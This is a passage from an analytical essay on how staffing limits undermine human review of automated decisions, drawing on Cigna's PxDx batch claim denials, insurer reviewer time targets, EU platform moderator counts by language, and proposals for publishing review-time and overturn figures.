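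Even a big team needs a long time to clear a large backlog. Michigan's unemployment agency had 800,000 open cases in December 2022. At half an hour per case, far less than a fraud investigation normally needs, 222 people would have taken a year to get through them.

### How headcount sets the threshold

Few managers will tolerate a growing backlog, so they will tend to change which files go into the queue. If the office's mismatch rule let income figures differ by 20% instead of 10%, the queue would shorten at once. A woman whose figures differ by 15% would get a reviewer before the change but not after it, although her file would be just as likely to contain an error.

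Some deferral methods explicitly account for the limit on reviewers' time. An office that only changes the threshold in its rule makes a staffing decision look like a judgement about risk. It could instead record both the threshold it uses and the one it would choose with unlimited staff, and estimate how many wrong decisions fall between them. Managers could use that estimate when they ask for money. If 15% of the files between the two thresholds are wrong, a sixth reviewer who reads 300 of them a month would reduce wrong decisions by about 23 a month.

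### 1.2 seconds a claim

The best-documented case of very fast review comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to pick out claims that didn't match its list of accepted tests and treatments for each illness. Cigna's doctors then reportedly signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

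In two months of 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The benefit office's reviewers would have needed 150,000 hours for the same number of claims. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average.

The system also led Cigna to refuse more claims. Having a nurse and a doctor look at a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims unread. Once a refusal cost almost nothing, Cigna could save money by refusing small claims too. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, its officials estimated that the company would turn down over 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim.

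Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed against one after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that these decisions come after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. Cigna (2025) denied in its court papers that PxDx is an "algorithm". But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the refusals, and that reviewing each one manually would have meant hiring many more doctors. He defended PxDx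 by saying that Cigna was entitled to refuse the claims anyway.

Patients sued in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. A judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). He held that the plan's wording rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm while a doctor merely "pushes the button". He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the patients had no standing to challenge PxDx, because they hadn't answered Cigna's evidence that it didn't use the system on their claims.

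The ruling let the claim about the broken promise continue, but a judge doesn't decide the merits at this stage, as Courthouse News notes. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides proposed in August, Cigna would respond in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

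### Reviewers with a target

Cigna's doctors also reviewed requests for approval before treatment, and they did look at those cases individually. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly spreadsheet that Cigna shared with more than 70 of its doctors. It listed a "handle time" of four minutes for each request. At four minutes a file, the benefit office's five reviewers could review 11,250 files a month, more than all the decisions the office makes.

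Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022, said four minutes was the most a doctor should spend, while Cigna said it was the average time doctors spent. The reporters multiplied each doctor's cases by the handle times, divided by the hours worked, and reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on the spreadsheet. In 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. Her manager had written that case volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denies that pay depended on refusals or handle times, and calls Day a disgruntled former employee.

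Day spent much of her time correcting other people's mistakes. Cigna had moved much of the nurses' preparatory work to the Philippines, and Day said that the files sent from there contained more and more errors. One listed a newborn's mother as the patient. Another recommended refusing a scan of the neck when the injury was to the hip. A colleague complained about the same files in an email, but these are one doctor's examples and can't show how common such errors were. Day also asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but said nobody would tell her.

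A target can also favour one outcome. Cigna argued that its doctors had no reason to refuse claims to save time, because approving them all would be faster. Another former Cigna doctor said that refusing was far quicker, since the nurses had already written the text. Suppose that at the benefit office, upholding a refusal takes five minutes because the letter is ready, and overturning one takes 30. A reviewer who overturns a fifth of the refusals averages ten minutes and finishes six files an hour, while one who upholds everything finishes 12. Only the reviewer who upholds everything can meet a target of ten an hour.

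People affected by a decision rarely know who reviewed it. A ProPublica article reports that the qualifications of insurers' doctors are largely hidden, and that an anaesthesiologist can overrule a patient's cancer specialist. According to testimony in a case about the insurer Aetna, one doctor can rule on 10,000 cases a year. That is about 11 minutes per case for a doctor working the same hours as the benefit office's reviewers.

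Training and recovery take time too. The social network X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes extensive training, refreshers and wellness initiatives for its reviewers, who may have to look at violent or abusive posts. If reviewers spend one hour in eight away from such material, the company loses an eighth of its reviewing time. Turnover can also reduce capacity. If reviewers stay for two years on average and work at half speed for the first six months, an office loses an eighth of its reviewing time, which at the benefit office would be about 190 files a month.

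### Six people for Estonian

Online platforms publish more about their reviewers than insurers do, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires it. Every six months, the largest platforms must report on their moderation teams, including moderators' qualifications and languages (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*).

The number of moderators varies widely by language. INACH, a network of groups against online hate, lists 4,187 English-language and ten Estonian-language moderators for YouTube in reports from 2024 and 2025. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, according to Euronews (2024). Six covered Estonian, eight covered both Croatian and Serbian, and none covered Maltese or Irish.

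A small team may not have too much work, because there are fewer posts in Estonian than in English. But keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each, so six moderators can keep roughly one on duty at a time after allowing for holidays and illness. If one is ill during a national election, the others can't easily catch up, whereas one absence makes little difference to a team of thousands. Even at the same workload per person, people who post in a small language can therefore expect longer or less predictable waits, or a moderator who doesn't speak their language.

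Appeals give some idea of how good the decisions are. Users can take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about removed posts, suspended accounts and potentially violating content left online. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. That isn't the platforms' overall error rate, since people with a strong case are more likely to take a dispute to one of these bodies.

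### Machines instead of moderators

According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), TikTok had 3,738 moderators in the first half of 2026, about 41% fewer than the 6,354 it had in 2024, although it had added 64 since the previous half-year. That is about one moderator for every 50,000 users. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads over the same six months, and that software took down 94.1% of them without human review.

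This is consistent with software replacing reviewers but doesn't prove it, because a company can also change its rules or move work to staff elsewhere. In 2024, TikTok was already cutting English, French and German moderators while adding others who weren't assigned to a language.

The workload is equally hard to judge. If people were involved in the other 5.9% of removals, they dealt with about 6.1 million, or 1,640 per moderator in six months. That is about 13 per working day, which seems light, but it leaves out the posts that moderators looked at and left online.

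Replacing reviewers with software may even improve some decisions. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person made results worse on average when the AI alone was more accurate than people alone. Much of what platforms remove is probably spam that software recognises easily. The case for replacing reviewers is weaker for satire, slang and small languages, and weaker still for appeals, which the Digital Services Act doesn't allow platforms to decide by software alone. If a platform cuts moderators in proportion to the first decisions it automates, it may have too few left to handle complaints, which don't necessarily fall at the same rate.

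### How skill fades

If software decides the ordinary cases, the remaining reviewers see only exceptions, and they slowly lose the knowledge that makes them useful. Suppose a tenth of the benefit office's claims come from self-employed people, so a caseworker who decided 300 claims a month saw 30 of them. Now the software decides almost all of these claims and sends her three a month. In a year she sees 36, about as many as she used to see in five weeks.

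She also loses her sense of what is normal. An unusual jump in pay stands out only to someone who has read many files without one, and a reviewer who receives only files with conflicting figures may come to see conflict as routine. New staff have a harder time because they no longer train on simple claims. De-Arteaga and colleagues had the same doubt about child-welfare workers hired after the risk tool was introduced.

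An organisation can also learn from thorough reviews. A few years into her job at Cigna, Day noticed that some doctors were prescribing an expensive immune treatment where it made no medical sense. Cigna had no policy on it, so she wrote one from the available evidence, which she said saved millions of dollars. A doctor signing batches of refusals would not have seen the pattern. Day could also ask specialists down the corridor, until Cigna closed its regional offices and its medical directors worked from home.

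The benefit office could slow the loss by having each reviewer decide 20 ordinary claims a month from scratch, without seeing the software's answer. This would take the reviewers 50 hours a month in total, a fifteenth of their time, and the files could also count towards the random sample that checks the software. It would also prepare reviewers to decide ordinary claims again in a month when the office has to switch the software off.

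### Should staffing limit automation?

A right to a human reviewer does little good if she has only 1.2 seconds or gets the file after the eviction. One response is to treat such a right as nominal and spend money on better software and audits instead. Green's argument against human oversight tends to support this response. The other is to require organisations to staff reviews properly and to let them automate only as many decisions as their reviewers can vouch for.

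The second view can be put as a formula. If a share s of automated decisions needs a review that takes t hours, and the reviewers have H hours, the organisation may automate at most

H / (s × t)

decisions. With 750 hours, half-hour reviews and 15% of cases going to review, the benefit office may automate 10,000 a month. If the new law raises the share to 25%, the limit drops to 6,000.

But people then have to decide the other 4,000 claims. At half an hour each, this takes 2,000 hours, so an office that was 500 hours short for reviews is now 2,000 hours short. Unless the office also hires people, a cap on automation makes claimants wait longer.

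The duty makes more sense as a requirement to spend some of the savings from automation on review. Without software, the office would need about 33 caseworkers to spend half an hour on each of 10,000 claims a month. It has five reviewers, and would need eight or nine to review 2,500 cases a month properly. The software would still save about 25 posts, so an office that says it can't afford three or four more reviewers has usually chosen to spend the savings on something else. This argument is weaker for offices that never had 33 caseworkers, and for platforms, where no workforce could have read every upload.

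An insurer without enough reviewers can pay the claims that aren't worth reviewing, as Cigna used to, but a benefit office can't lawfully pay people who don't qualify. California's SB 1120 already comes close to imposing a staffing duty on insurers, because only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. An insurer there that wants to refuse more claims on that ground needs more of these professionals' time.

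A staffing duty can also fail if it covers only the number of reviewers. Cigna had properly licensed doctors, and their signatures could have satisfied a rule that required only a doctor for each refusal. The duty therefore also needs some measure of what reviewers do with a file.

### Figures worth publishing

Research offers little help so far. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers on governance measured neither human oversight nor redress. Many called for oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

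The Digital Services Act shows that publishing such figures is feasible. Since February 2026, platforms have used standard templates for their reports. A dashboard by Maynard combines the reports of 33 services and covers appeals, moderators by language and the accuracy of automated decisions, but lists no table on the time moderators spend on a case. Platforms must publish the median time they take to answer complaints, but that measures how long users wait, which can be days even if a moderator spends only seconds on the complaint.

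An organisation that promises human review should publish how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overturn decisions and how long people wait. Average review time can mislead, so the organisation should give the share of reviews that took less than a minute and the share that took more than half an hour. It should report overturn rates separately for cases reviewed on request, cases routed to reviewers and a random sample, because these groups contain very different shares of wrong decisions. It should publish the median wait and the wait for the slowest tenth of cases. It should also publish the number of files still open at the end of the month, because figures for closed cases alone would leave out the people who have waited longest.

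The benefit office could then test its 18-minute option before adopting it. It would give reviewers 18 minutes for each of 300 randomly chosen files and 30 minutes for each of another 300, then have independent assessors re-examine all 600 without knowing how long each review had taken. The re-examination would take 600 hours at an hour a file, and the test would have a good chance of detecting a drop in d from 0.8 to 0.5. If d hardly changed, the office could move to the shorter time and review everyone's case. If it dropped that far, the office would have evidence for hiring more reviewers, and claimants would know how much worse the faster reviews were.
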